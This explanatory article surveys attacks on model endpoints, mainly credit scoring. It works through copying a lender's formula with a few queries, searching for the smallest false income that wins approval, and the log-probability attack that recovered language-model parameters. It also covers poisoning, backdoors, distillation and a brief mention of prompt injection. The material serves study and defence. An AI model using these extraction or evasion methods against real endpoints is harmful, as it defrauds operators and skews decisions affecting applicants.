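# Attacks on prediction APIs and model endpoints that produce discriminatory or manipulated outputs

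## What is a model endpoint, and what can an attacker want from it?

Banks, insurers, employers and online shops use trained models to score people and transactions. The model usually runs on a server. Other programs send it a description of a case over a network and get back a score, a decision or, from a language model, text. The interface that takes the inputs and returns the outputs is the model's endpoint, or prediction API (application programming interface). If customers can use an endpoint, attackers can too. Some want a loan they do not qualify for, some want other people to be refused, and some want to make the company behind the model look bad.

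The study of such attacks is called adversarial machine learning. The taxonomy in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the closest the field has to an official vocabulary. It separates predictive systems, which output a label or a number, from generative systems, which produce text or images. It reports that predictive systems still made up most industrial uses in early 2025. Credit scoring, fraud detection and much of the screening of job applicants use predictive systems.

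### One request from start to finish

Suppose a lender decides on small loans with a model that uses only two facts about an applicant: yearly income in thousands, and the debt ratio, meaning the share of income that goes on debt payments. The model computes

logit = −1.0 + 0.04 × income − 3.0 × debt ratio

and converts the result into an estimated probability of repayment with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−logit)). A logit of zero corresponds to a probability of exactly 0.5. The lender approves when the probability is at least 0.5, so in practice it approves whenever the logit is zero or more.

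An applicant with an income of 40 (in thousands) and a debt ratio of 0.35 fills in the form on the lender's website. The site sends the two numbers to the endpoint in a request, along with a key that identifies the caller. The server first checks that the key is valid, that the caller has not sent too many requests in the last minute, and that both numbers are present and within a plausible range. It then computes the score as −1.0 + 1.6 − 1.05 = −0.45, which gives a probability of about 0.39. This is below the threshold, so the lender declines the application. The server returns the response to the website and logs the input, the score, the decision, the time and the caller's identity.

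Each of these steps matters to an attacker. The income figure is the applicant's own claim unless somebody checks it against a payslip, and a range check will reject a negative income but not a believable lie. The response may contain only the word "declined" or also the probability, and a caller can learn much more about the formula from 0.39 than from a refusal. The log is often the lender's only evidence if it later suspects that something went wrong.

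The response may also include an explanation. US law requires lenders to give reasons when they turn people down, in an adverse action notice, and two kinds of explanation are common in the technical literature. A feature attribution assigns each input feature a share of a prediction. Shapley values, which come from game theory, are the best-known kind. Suppose the reference is an applicant with income 50 and debt ratio 0.30, whose logit is 0.10. The declined applicant's lower income then accounts for −0.40 and the higher debt ratio for −0.15, for a total difference of −0.55. A counterfactual explanation gives a small change to the input that would have changed the decision. For the declined applicant, it could be a debt ratio of 0.20 at the same income or an income of 51.25 at the same debt ratio, since either brings the logit to zero.

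A language model behind an endpoint goes through roughly the same steps, but the input is free text, the checks are filters that look for forbidden content, and no single threshold separates a good answer from a bad one. Its outputs can also have wider consequences, because companies connect these models to internal databases and give them tools such as a web browser.

### What a caller can see

Black-box access is the ability to send inputs to a model and see its outputs, but not its parameters, code or training data. Anyone who can apply for the loan has it. Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical kind because they need only the interfaces that exist for normal use. A white-box attack, at the other extreme, assumes full knowledge of the system and serves mainly to test how a model would hold up in the worst case. Many real situations fall in between. For example,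 the lender's form asks about income and debts, so an applicant already knows roughly which features go into the score.

An attacker with black-box access can try to compensate for not seeing inside the model by building a surrogate, a model trained to imitate another from its inputs and outputs. Attackers use surrogates to plan, testing thousands of fake applications on their own computer without the lender noticing. Owners also use surrogates to test a complicated model or explain it with a simpler one. Building a surrogate does not require queries if someone can match published scores with other records. The news organisation ProPublica did this with COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. Other researchers have criticised ProPublica's analysis, but it showed that outsiders can study a closed model this way.

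### Manipulated and discriminatory outputs

A manipulated output is one that an attacker has caused and that the model's owner would reject if they knew how it arose. If the declined applicant pays off debts until the ratio falls to 0.20 and then applies again, the lender would accept the approval, because the applicant really is a better risk. If the applicant instead hides a car loan to reach 0.20, the endpoint receives the same numbers and returns the same approval. The lender would withdraw that approval if it learned about the loan, but it can't detect the manipulation from the output alone.

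Discriminatory outputs treat people worse because of a protected trait, such as race or sex, or form a pattern that disadvantages a protected group without justification. A model can produce them without an attacker. *Proposed Guidelines for the Responsible Use of Explainable Machine Learning* (Hall, Gill and Schmidt, 2019) attributes unintentional discrimination to badly specified models, inaccurate or incomplete data, and data in which features relate to one another differently across groups.

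Manipulated and discriminatory outputs overlap only in part. When a fraudster tricks a model into approving a loan, the output is manipulated but usually not discriminatory. A model trained on decades of biased lending discriminates without any manipulation. If an employee plants a rule against one ethnic group, the outputs are both manipulated and discriminatory. Security researchers have mostly studied manipulation, while fairness researchers have mostly studied discrimination. Vassilev and colleagues expressly exclude failures without an adversary from their taxonomy.

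### The adverse impact ratio

Finding a discriminatory pattern requires comparing groups. The usual measure is the adverse impact ratio, the rate of favourable outcomes in a protected group divided by the rate in the comparison group. If the lender approves 45% of applicants in the protected group and 60% in the comparison group, the ratio is 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75. That is below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.80, which comes from the 1978 US guidelines on employee selection. Model builders later adopted the threshold for other uses. *An Introduction to Machine Learning Interpretability* (Hall and Gill, 2019) describes a gap of 20% as a common threshold for concern.

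The rule's official standing in the United States is now much weaker. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination. In December the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission approved a final rule rescinding them, according to SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026). Before that decision, the National Law Review had reported a projected effective date of January 2027 and quoted the commission's statement that other agencies' use of the guidelines would not change. Rescinding the guidelines does not change Title VII itself. Lenders only ever borrowed the rule as a benchmark, since a separate law, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, governs discrimination in credit.

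A ratio of 0.75 means that the lender approved the two groups at different rates. It does not prove that anyone intended to discriminate or that the lender broke the law. The employment law firm Ogletree Deakins describes adverse-impact analysis as a statistical method for measuring whether outcomes differ, and distinguishes it from the legal theories under which someone might sue. If the two groups differ in income and debt, a formula based on those factors will still approve them at different rates, even if it contains nothing about group membership. The ratio can't be used to determine whether the lender is justified in using income and debt that way.

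Sample size also matters. If each group has 20 applicants, with 9 approved in one and 12 in the other, the ratio of approval rates is 0.75. A gap that large would occur by chance about two times in five even if the true approval rates were equal. With 200 applicants in each group, 90 and 120 approvals give the same ratio, but the gap would occur by chance only about three times in a thousand.

A ratio above 0.80 does not rule out a problem either. Suppose a lender would normally approve 570 of 1,000 applicants in the protected group and 60% of the comparison group, which gives a ratio of 0.95. If an attacker plants a rule that rejects 60 of those 570 people, approvals in the protected group fall to 51% and the ratio falls to 0.85. That would not trigger an alarm set at 0.80, even though 60 people have lost loans because of sabotage. If the ratio did fall below 0.80, the figure alone would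 not show whether the cause was sabotage, biased training data or a change in who applies.

### What attackers are after

An attacker's simplest aim is to get a better decision for themselves, such as a large loan, a small insurance premium, a discount meant for somebody else, or a risk score low enough for parole. The declined applicant in the example needs to raise the logit by 0.45, and falsely reporting an income of 52 would do that. The lender bears the loss, which often appears months later, mixed in with ordinary defaults. The loss grows if the applicant tells other people what worked.

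Other attackers want someone else to get a worse decision. They might make a model refuse loans to a particular group or flag a competitor's transactions as fraud. These attackers may gain nothing except the harm itself, which makes them hard to identify by asking who profited.

The literature has no settled name for an attack that makes a working model refuse one group of people. Patrick Hall, who published a catalogue of attacks on ordinary predictive models in 2019, calls it a violation of the model's "availability" and compares it to a denial-of-service attack, in which someone floods a website so that legitimate users cannot reach it. He uses "integrity" for violations that benefit the attacker. Vassilev and colleagues, writing for NIST, define an availability attack as one that disrupts other people's timely and reliable access to the service, and an integrity attack as one that makes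 the system produce the predictions the attacker wants. Refusing one group on an attacker's behalf would therefore count as an integrity violation under NIST's definitions and an availability violation under Hall's.

The remaining aim is to make the system do something embarrassing or illegal that the public will attribute to the operator. Language models are the obvious target. Their owners restrict what the models may produce, and Vassilev's slide presentation for NIST gives the example of restrictions meant to prevent outputs that could harm others. An attacker who gets around these restrictions may want only a screenshot of the output. One bad answer is enough for that, whereas someone who wants to cheat a lender at scale needs a method that works repeatedly. Scoring models are also exposed, though less dramatically. Hall and Gill point out that even a company not covered by credit laws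 can suffer when the press reports that its model discriminates, and that customers may then leave.

Some attacks seek information instead of a particular output. Model extraction builds a working copy of a model from its answers to queries, and membership inference uses a model's outputs to work out whether a given record was in its training data. Both are harmful in themselves, and they also help with the attacks described above. For example, someone with a copy of the lender's formula can find the smallest false change to an application that would get it approved.

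### Outsiders and insiders

What an attacker can do depends heavily on whether they have inside access. Vassilev and colleagues list the capabilities that attacks on predictive models require, and most of these fit either an outsider or an insider. An outsider can send queries and alter the inputs they submit. Controlling the training data, its labels, the model's parameters or the source code normally requires inside access.

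An outsider attacking the credit model has to work with the existing formula and look for inputs that get approved, which is called evasion. An insider can change the formula. With access to the training data, they can mark bad loans as good for people like themselves, which is a form of poisoning. With access to the scoring code, they can add a line that approves any application containing a secret combination of values, which is a backdoor. The insider's change also applies to every later applicant, including those who had no contact with the attacker.

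Hall's impression was that at many firms a large number of employees, consultants and contractors can access the training data with little oversight, though Hall gives no figures. Companies tend to think of insiders as a few trusted engineers.

The boundary between insiders and outsiders is also not firm. An intruder with a stolen password has an insider's powers, and so does the author of a software library that the model depends on. A chapter in a later book, O'Reilly's *Security for Machine Learning*, lists malware hidden in third-party software, models and data as a threat separate from both insiders and external adversaries. Language models give outsiders some access by design, because developers train them partly on text from the internet, which anyone can write, and a deployed model may read web pages and emails from strangers. In prompt injection, an attacker places text in the material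 a language model reads to change what the model does. The attacker need never send a query to the endpoint.

### Hall's catalogue of 2019

Many of these ideas are older than the commercial use of machine learning in lending. Vassilev and colleagues date the first poisoning attacks to 2006, against a system that generated signatures for computer worms, and to 2008, against spam filters. By the late 2010s, academic work on machine learning security had largely moved to neural networks, but few of the practitioners known to Hall, then a senior director at the software company H2O.ai, used the methods it covered. Hall's *Proposals for model vulnerability and security*, published by O'Reilly in March 2019, describes six attacks on the models they did use, which were linear and tree-based models trained on fixed tables of data.

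| Hall's name | What the attacker does | Access needed | Usual term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Changes training data so that the model favours or penalises certain people | Training data | Poisoning |
| Watermark attack | Adds scoring code that reacts to an odd combination of inputs, such as age 0 with 99 years at one address | Production code | Backdoor |
| Inversion by surrogate model | Collects many predictions and trains an imitation of the model | Queries | Model extraction |
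| Membership inference by surrogate model | Trains a second layer of models to tell whether a person's record was in the training data | Queries | Membership inference |
| Adversarial example | Engineers an input, however strange it looks, that gets the wanted decision | Queries | Evasion |
| Impersonation | Copies the details of a kind of person who gets the wanted decision | Queries | Evasion |

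Hall's more original suggestion was that the tools used to explain models, test them for fairness and debug them could also protect them. A bank that already compares approval rates across groups for legal reasons might notice that someone had poisoned its data. A team that builds a surrogate of its own model might find out what an attacker could learn from one. Hall also thought that stricter authentication and limits on the number of predictions might stop several of the attacks.

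Hall disclaimed any expertise in security and presented the O'Reilly post as a brainstorm. He called the attacks "plausible" and the defences "tentative", and reported no test of whether any of the defences works. In August 2019 Hall and Gill claimed more firmly that interpretable models and tools for debugging, explanation and fairness can mitigate both the hacking of prediction APIs and discriminatory decisions, though they added that direct hacks of machine learning models "still appear rare". Their text came out of a collaboration between its publisher and H2O.ai, and it opens with an advertisement for H2O.ai's software, which offered explanations and basic disparate impact testing. This commercial interest does not make the claim wrong, but it is a reason to look for independent evidence.

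In the O'Reilly post, Hall also acknowledged a difficulty with the proposal, warning that a determined attacker can use explanation techniques to learn more about a complicated model than the team that runs it knows. Later in 2019, Hall and colleagues wrote that explanation methods can help people steal models or data through public prediction APIs, and that returning explanations alongside predictions makes it easier to compromise sensitive training data.

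## How can a model be copied through its prediction API?

Someone who wants to cheat the lender could keep sending false applications until one is approved, but each attempt uses up a query and leaves an entry in the lender's log. If the attacker first copies the model and tests false applications on the copy, the log contains only the queries used to build the copy and the one application that worked.

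Copying a model first can greatly reduce the number of queries an attack needs. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) tested this on a model that recognises the faces of 40 people, trying to reconstruct those faces from the model's outputs. Doing this directly through the endpoint takes about 20,600 queries per face, or roughly 800,000 for all 40. They copied the model with 41,216 queries and reconstructed all 40 faces from the copy. The images looked the same as those reconstructed from the original model.

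### Three queries for three parameters

The lender's formula is a logistic regression, a common type of model. An attacker who guesses this has three unknown numbers to find: the constant, the weight on income and the weight on the debt ratio. If the endpoint returns the probability p, the attacker can undo the conversion with logit = ln(p / (1 − p)). Each response then gives one linear equation in the three unknowns, and three independent equations are enough to solve for them.

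| Income (thousands) | Debt ratio | Probability returned | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.2689 | −1 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.9526 | 3 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.0180 | −4 |

With both inputs at zero, the logit equals the constant, so the constant is −1. Raising income to 100 adds 4 to the logit, which makes the weight on income 0.04. Raising the debt ratio to 1 subtracts 3, so its weight is −3, and the attacker now has the lender's exact formula.

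The server's range check might reject an applicant with no income whose debt payments equal all of it. The attacker can instead use ordinary-looking applicants, such as (30, 0.2), (60, 0.2) and (30, 0.5). Any three work if they don't lie on one straight line when plotted.

Rounding the probabilities to two decimal places gives the lender only limited protection. The three responses become 0.27, 0.95 and 0.02, and the attacker's copy becomes −0.995 + 0.0394 × income − 2.90 × debt ratio. For the declined applicant, whose debt ratio is 0.35, this copy puts the income needed for approval at about 51.0, while the true figure is 51.25. An attacker who claimed an income of 51 would still be declined, but a claim of 52 would succeed.

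### When only the decision comes back

Suppose the endpoint returns "approved" or "declined" and nothing else. The attacker can no longer write down equations, but can still search for the point where the decision flips. At a debt ratio of 0, the lender declines an income of 0 and approves an income of 100. The attacker tries 50, then the middle of whichever half contains the flip, and so on. Ten halvings locate the threshold, 25, to within 0.1. A second search at a debt ratio of 0.35 finds 51.25. These two points fix the whole boundary:

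income needed for approval = 25 + 75 × debt ratio

This takes about two dozen queries instead of three, and the attacker learns less. The formula −2.0 + 0.08 × income − 6.0 × debt ratio would produce the same decisions as the model's formula but different probabilities, so an attacker who sees only yes-or-no answers can't tell which formula the model uses. This hardly matters to someone planning a false application, who only needs to know the decision boundary.

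Tramèr and colleagues compared the two situations on logistic regressions with up to 112 features. When the API returned probabilities, copying a model with d features took d + 1 queries, or 41 on average. When it returned only decisions, a search of the kind just described, which Lowd and Meek had devised earlier, took about 2,050. An alternative that needed fewer queries was to train a surrogate on the answers received so far, send the inputs about which it was least certain, and retrain. After 827 queries on average, the surrogate agreed with the original on more than 99% of tested inputs. Hiding the probabilities multiplied the number of queries by 20 to 50, but the total was still low for models this small. An endpoint that returns explanations along with its scores takes fewer queries to copy.

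### The attacks on Amazon and BigML

In 2016 several companies let customers upload data, train a model and sell access to it by the query. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and BigML all returned precise confidence values with each prediction. Tramèr and colleagues used public data to set up models in their own Amazon and BigML accounts, then copied them through the ordinary endpoints. They ran other attacks locally.

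| Model | What the attacker received | Queries | Agreement with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on census records (Amazon) | Probabilities | 1,485 | 100% of tested inputs |
| Decision tree on German credit records (BigML) | Decision and confidence | 1,150 | 100% of tested inputs |
| Neural network with 2,225 parameters (local) | Probabilities | 11,125 | 99.96% |
| Neural networks, average of several (local) | Decisions only | 108,200 | 99.16% |

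The Amazon attack took two and a half minutes and cost 15 cents. It needed more than d + 1 queries because Amazon first sorted each numeric input into bins, and the attackers had to find the edges of those bins. The attackers could also learn something about the private training data from the edges, because Amazon had placed them so that each bin held an equal share of the data.

Decision trees required a different method. A tree sorts applicants into leaves through a series of questions ("is income above 45?"), and everyone at the same leaf gets the same confidence value. The value jumps instead of changing smoothly, so there is no equation to solve. However, if only one leaf has a confidence value of 0.8372, that value identifies the leaf. The attacker changes one input at a time, watches for a different value, and finds the threshold by repeatedly halving the range that contains it. Doing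 this for every feature and every new leaf maps out the tree.

The method is weaker when many leaves share a value. One tree, trained on a survey about how people like their steak, had 193 leaves but only 28 distinct values, and the basic attack matched it on 92% of test cases. BigML also accepted queries with missing answers and returned the value at the node where the tree could go no further. Tramèr and colleagues used this to copy the steak tree perfectly. For a tax model with 318 leaves, incomplete queries cut the total number of queries needed from 101,057 to 29,609.

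For neural networks, the attacker can write down the same kind of equations but cannot solve them exactly, so they train a surrogate to fit the responses as closely as possible. This is similar to the general approach of learned extraction, in which the attacker collects plausible inputs, has the endpoint label them, and trains a model on the results. An attacker with plenty of unlabelled examples can need very few queries. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, copied a classifier of house-number photographs with 250 queries. Their copy was right 95.8% of the time, compared with 97.4% for the original. They assumed that the attacker already had the 73,257 training photographs, without labels.

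### Matching accuracy or matching decisions

Jagielski and colleagues distinguish two things an attacker might want from a copy. Accuracy is the share of cases in which the copy is correct, and fidelity is the share in which it gives the same answer as the original, mistakes included. Two models that are each right 90% of the time can disagree in up to 20% of cases if they make their mistakes on different people.

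A rival lender that steals the model to use it wants accuracy. If the original wrongly refuses reliable borrowers with low incomes, the rival would prefer a copy without that flaw. Someone planning a manipulation needs fidelity, because they need to predict what this particular lender will do. *Extracting Cloud-based Model with Prior Knowledge* (2023), a paper on copying commercial cloud models, therefore defines success as reaching a chosen level of fidelity within a fixed number of queries.

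Fidelity is harder to get by training. Jagielski and colleagues assumed an attacker with every advantage, including the original's training images and settings, and trained copies of a model that classifies pictures of clothing. The copies agreed with the original on 93.4% of ordinary test images. Agreement fell to 67.1% on images altered to fool the original, the kind of input the attacker mostly cares about, and to 60.2% on random noise. Fixing the random choices made during training barely improved agreement on ordinary images.

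An imperfect copy may still be enough for an attacker who wants to fool the target model. Tramèr and colleagues cite concurrent work by Papernot and others, in which surrogates that agreed with the target only about 80% of the time were good enough to design inputs that fooled it. The attacker needs only one input that works and can check a promising candidate with a single query to the real endpoint, so higher fidelity mainly reduces the number of failed candidates.

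### What log-probabilities revealed about language models

Nobody has copied a large commercial language model exactly through its endpoint, but in 2024 two research groups recovered precise facts about some of these models. The method depends on how the models produce output. At each step, the network condenses the text so far into a list of h numbers, where h is the hidden dimension. An output layer, a matrix with one row for each token (a word or part of a word) in the vocabulary, turns this list into one score, called a logit, for each token. A final function converts the logits into probabilities.

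The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden dimension, h, which restricts the possible outputs. Suppose a toy model has three tokens and a hidden dimension of 1, and its output layer is the column (2, −1, 3). If the hidden number is 1, the logits are (2, −1, 3). If it is 2, they are (4, −2, 6). Every possible output lies on one line through three-dimensional space, so an outsider who plots a few of them can see that h is 1. In a real model, the outputs fill a space of h dimensions. The attacker collects full outputs for different prompts until new ones are linear combinations of the old ones. The number of linearly independent outputs is h.

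Commercial endpoints did not return full outputs. OpenAI's gave log-probabilities (logarithms of the probabilities) for only the five most likely tokens. It also let callers add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens, a feature meant for encouraging or banning particular words. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used both features to recover the full output. They added a large bias to four tokens, which pushed them into the top five alongside the token that was already most likely, then subtracted the known bias to get the true gaps between the logits. They repeated this for the rest of the vocabulary, four tokens at a time, and then for other prompts.

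With OpenAI's permission, they found hidden dimensions of 1,024 and 2,048 for two older models, ada and babbage, and recovered the output layers of both for under $20. The recovered layers matched the real ones up to a change of coordinates that cannot be determined from the outputs alone. For one version of gpt-3.5-turbo, finding the hidden dimension cost about $200. OpenAI confirmed the number but asked them not to publish it. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently estimated gpt-3.5-turbo's dimension at about 4,096. They measured between 4,600 and 4,650 but guessed 4,096 because designers usually pick powers of two and faulty responses would push the measurement up.

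Google changed its API in response to the attack, and OpenAI followed on March 3, 2024, according to the project page for *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. A developer in the OpenAI forum thread *Logit_bias does not work now* noticed that the bias still affected which words came out but no longer changed the log-probabilities that the endpoint returned. OpenAI's help pages still list the bias setting for supported models. Carlini and colleagues had shown that an attacker can reconstruct logits from the bias alone, by observing which token the model outputs, at 3.7 queries per logit instead of 0.25. The attack therefore needs many more queries after the change but remains possible in principle. Finlayson and colleagues thought that removing the bias setting altogether would prevent the attack, but that customers would lose a useful feature.

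An output layer is of little use to someone who wants to manipulate a model. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences and no obvious way to extend the attack beyond that layer. The attack matters more to people who design endpoints, because it combined two seemingly harmless features to give outsiders access to private parameters.

### Copying language models by the million

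A competitor can copy a model without recovering its parameters by training its own model on the answers the API returns. This is called distillation, and companies routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of distilling its Claude models without permission. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts: over 13 million by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek.

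The queries focused on coding, tool use and step-by-step reasoning. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek asked Claude in some prompts to write out the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer, which makes good training material. The laboratories bought access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying traffic with ordinary customers' requests. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

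These are one company's accusations against its competitors. Anthropic says that it identified the laboratories with high confidence from network addresses and account data, and that in some cases other companies had seen the same activity. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) reported the claims the day Anthropic made them. Anthropic also cites the episode to support export controls on advanced chips, which it already favoured.

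The number of exchanges doesn't show how much the copying helped. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 120 studies, cites earlier research in which imitation mostly transferred a model's style and rarely its knowledge or abilities. MiniMax's quick switch to the new model suggests that it thought the answers were worth having, though. Either way, this is copying for accuracy. Anthropic warns that the resulting models are unlikely to keep Claude's safeguards, and a copy without them wouldn't reliably show what Claude refuses to do.

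### Finding out who was in the training data

The same query access allows membership inference, which means working out whether a particular record was in the training data. Models often fit their training records more closely than new ones, so an attacker who already has somebody's record can submit it and check whether the model is unusually confident. If a lender trained its model only on people who had defaulted on earlier loans, a positive result would reveal that the person had defaulted. The formula in the example would reveal almost nothing if the lender had fitted it to thousands of borrowers, because one person barely affects its three parameters. A large decision tree with a leaf that contains a single past borrower is much more vulnerable.

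A faithful copy also helps with membership inference, since the attacker needs the original's confidence as well as its decisions. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, add that poisoning the training data can make a model considerably more vulnerable. For language models, the results are mixed. Zhou and colleagues describe a large evaluation in which membership inference on pretraining data did barely better than guessing. Many earlier attacks had succeeded because the training texts differed in other ways from the texts they were compared with, so an attacker could tell the two sets apart without learning anything about membership. Zhou and colleagues consider the smaller, more repetitive data that customers use for fine-tuning to be at greater risk.

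### Where copying is still expensive or inaccurate

Exact copying works best on small, simple models. Jagielski and colleagues recovered the weights of neural networks with one hidden layer, but assumed that the endpoint returned raw logits at very high precision. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) describes a parallel attempt at deeper networks that took tens to hundreds of millions of queries and in practice recovered at most the first two layers.

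Jagielski and colleagues proved that some models can be designed to be hard to copy. Their example is a small network that outputs zero everywhere except in one tiny region. Finding that region can take p^k queries, where p is the number of values each input can have and k grows with the width of the network. With 256 values and k = 4, that is more than four billion queries. For the same reason, a copy built from ordinary queries would probably miss a backdoor triggered by one unusual combination of inputs.

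The published experiments also leave out much of what lenders use. Tramèr and colleagues did not attack ensembles, which combine the predictions of many trees, and suspected that attackers would get only a rough copy of them. Their attacks on Amazon and BigML also relied on being able to send any input. A real lender may take some inputs from a credit bureau, where the applicant can't see or change them, and may require a verified identity for each application. Sending two dozen queries is easy for a script with an API key, but much harder for a person who has to apply for a loan each time. The lender may also notice the pattern or retrain its model before the attacker has finished.

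## How do people manipulate a deployed model to get the decision they want?

The lender in the running example would approve the declined applicant at a debt ratio of 0.20 or at an income of 51.25. Someone planning an evasion usually has many such false changes to choose from and wants the cheapest one:

minimise cost(x, x′) subject to score(x′) ≥ threshold and x′ feasible

Here x is the true application and x′ is the one the attacker submits. The cost can include money, effort and the risk of getting caught.

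*Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (2026) computes the exact minimum cost of changing a detector's verdict on a fraudulent website from "phishing" to "legitimate". It assigns a cost to each change the site's owner could make to the site's description, and an infinite cost to changes the owner can't make. A standard search algorithm then finds the sequence of changes with the lowest total cost. Attackers with few queries may miss that sequence, but the detector remains weak as long as a low-cost one exists.

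How hard it is to manipulate a lender's decision depends on what the lender checks as well as on its formula. An applicant can easily state a false income if nobody checks it, but if the lender asks for a payslip, hiding a loan may be easier than forging the payslip.

### What an applicant can actually change

A loan applicant can't change their date of birth or remove a past default from a credit bureau's records. The applicant can change other features, but the lender checks those. Features also have to be consistent with each other, and this constraint is harder to see in a list of inputs.

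The debt ratio, for example, depends on income. An applicant with an income of 40 and a ratio of 0.35 pays 14 a year on debts. Claiming an income of 51.25 with the ratio still at 0.35 implies payments of almost 18, and a lender that can see the actual payments would notice the mismatch. A more careful applicant leaves the payments at 14 and lets the ratio fall as the claimed income rises. The applicant then needs to claim only 47.3 instead of 51.25, because the ratio drops to about 0.296 and the logit reaches zero.

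Much of the research ignores such restrictions. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a systematic review, found that attacks without feasibility checks often produce unrealistic records. Where studies did include checks, these ranged from simplistic assumptions to detailed models of the domain. Thirteen studies relied mostly on generative models to keep altered records realistic. The review cites one study in which up to 99% of generated samples broke the constraints.

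Researchers can also extract the rules from data. *CaFA* (2025) searches example records for combinations of values that never occur together, alters a record to fool the model, and then moves the result to a nearby record that satisfies the rules. On three datasets, this produced more successful feasible attacks than earlier methods, with less effort from the attacker. But rules extracted from data only show which records look possible, not whether a particular applicant could produce the documents to support them.

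In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) let their attack change every feature of recorded network traffic. They warned that the results show a weakness in the model but don't establish that anyone could generate such traffic. They also compared each attack with random noise of the same size, which is a useful check because a model that random noise can fool is simply unstable. The optimised attack did better than noise in most settings.

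### False figures, borrowed profiles and real improvement

People who want a better score can report something false, as in the examples above, or impersonate a kind of person the model scores highly. For example, an applicant who knows that the lender approved a friend with an income of 60 and a debt ratio of 0.25 can copy those figures, which give a logit of 0.65. This is a bigger lie than approval requires, but the applicant doesn't need the formula, a surrogate copy of the model or test queries.

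Applicants can also improve their finances for real, which the lender would welcome. Refinancing a loan over a longer term is a grey area. It lowers the yearly payments, and therefore the ratio, but the applicant owes as much as before, so the score rises by more than the risk falls. Fraud checks can't catch this because every figure on the form is true. The remedy is a better feature, such as total debt.

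The experiments below measure only how often altered records change a decision. When a record is altered to show that a debt was paid off, they can't distinguish a lie from a real improvement, because no actual person paid the debt or falsely claimed to.

### Experiments on credit models

Published success rates on credit data vary widely, mostly because studies differ in what the attacker can see and change. *Boundary on the Table* (Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues, 2025) reports rates at the high end, against models trained on a public dataset of credit card applications. The attacker, who sees only the model's decisions, ranks the features by their Shapley values and changes the influential ones until the decision flips. The attacker then narrows down the point where it flips and moves features back towards their original values while the new decision holds.

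With at most 10 iterations per application, the attack succeeded 95.8% of the time against XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees, and 97.4% of the time against logistic regression. Earlier black-box attacks on the same dataset succeeded 32% to 86% of the time, depending on the model.

The attack's ten iterations require more access than ten queries would, because calculating Shapley values takes many extra evaluations of the model or of a copy. The attack kept each value within its permitted range and category, a much weaker requirement than being able to document the value. Kazoom and colleagues tested no defences.

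Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, imposed stricter rules but gave the attacker full knowledge of the model. Their credit dataset has 28 features and nine formulas that any altered application must satisfy. The attack first follows the model's gradient, the direction in which the score changes fastest, and repairs the record after each step to satisfy the formulas. If this fails, it switches to an evolutionary search.

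Djilani and colleagues mainly attacked tabular foundation models, which are pretrained on synthetic tables and make predictions from labelled examples supplied with each new case. Under attack, two of these models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, classified 8.5% and 10.2% of the targeted cases correctly. A specialised neural network called STG classified 52.6% correctly, and 81.5% after adversarial training, which adds attacked examples to the training data. Including attacked examples among those supplied to a foundation model raised its accuracy under attack from about 10% to 41%. They also found that attacks designed on a foundation model often work against XGBoost and random forests (another method built on many trees), so an attacker with little data can use a foundation model as an easily built surrogate.

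### What adversarial training does for a lender

*Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test of this defence on loans. The researchers used about 396,000 loans from Lending Club, an American company that matched borrowers with investors, and trained a logistic regression, a neural network and a transformer. Their gradient-based attacks could change only income, the debt ratio, the balance on credit cards and similar accounts, and the share of available credit in use.

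FGSM, the simplest of these attacks, moves each permitted feature by a fixed amount in the direction that makes the loan look safer. Against the lender's formula in the running example, it raises income and lowers the debt ratio. DeepFool instead looks for the smallest change that crosses the threshold. The table shows what share of the loans that later defaulted each model caught. "Mixed training" means a fifth of the training data came from several attacks combined.

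| Model | No attack | FGSM | DeepFool | No attack, after mixed training | DeepFool, after mixed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 75.8% | 65.0% | 56.2% | 74.6% | 75.9% |
| Neural network | 77.3% | 69.8% | 75.1% | 71.9% | 70.5% |
| Transformer | 75.9% | 65.6% | 50.5% | 75.0% | 75.6% |

The transformer still caught half of the defaults under the worst attack, whereas Kazoom and colleagues reported near-total failure. Mixed training repaired most of the damage for two of the models, but the neural network caught fewer defaults with this defence than without it, both under DeepFool and when nobody attacked.

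Some of the improvements are misleading. After mixed training, the transformer caught 95.4% of defaulters who used FGSM, compared with 75.0% of those who didn't cheat. Niewzwaag and colleagues explain that FGSM shifts features by a fixed amount, and the model learns to recognise the shift. A real applicant would do better to stop using FGSM or to send the true figures. The 95.4% measures how well the model detects one particular attack and is little evidence that it can resist people who adapt.

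A defence can raise a model's overall accuracy while making it worse at catching defaults. When Niewzwaag and colleagues trained the transformer on FGSM alone, its accuracy on honest applications rose from 82.4% to 84.6%, but the share of defaults it caught fell from 75.9% to 68.4%. Most borrowers repay, so a model can gain accuracy by approving more people. But a lender loses more from a default than from turning away a good customer.

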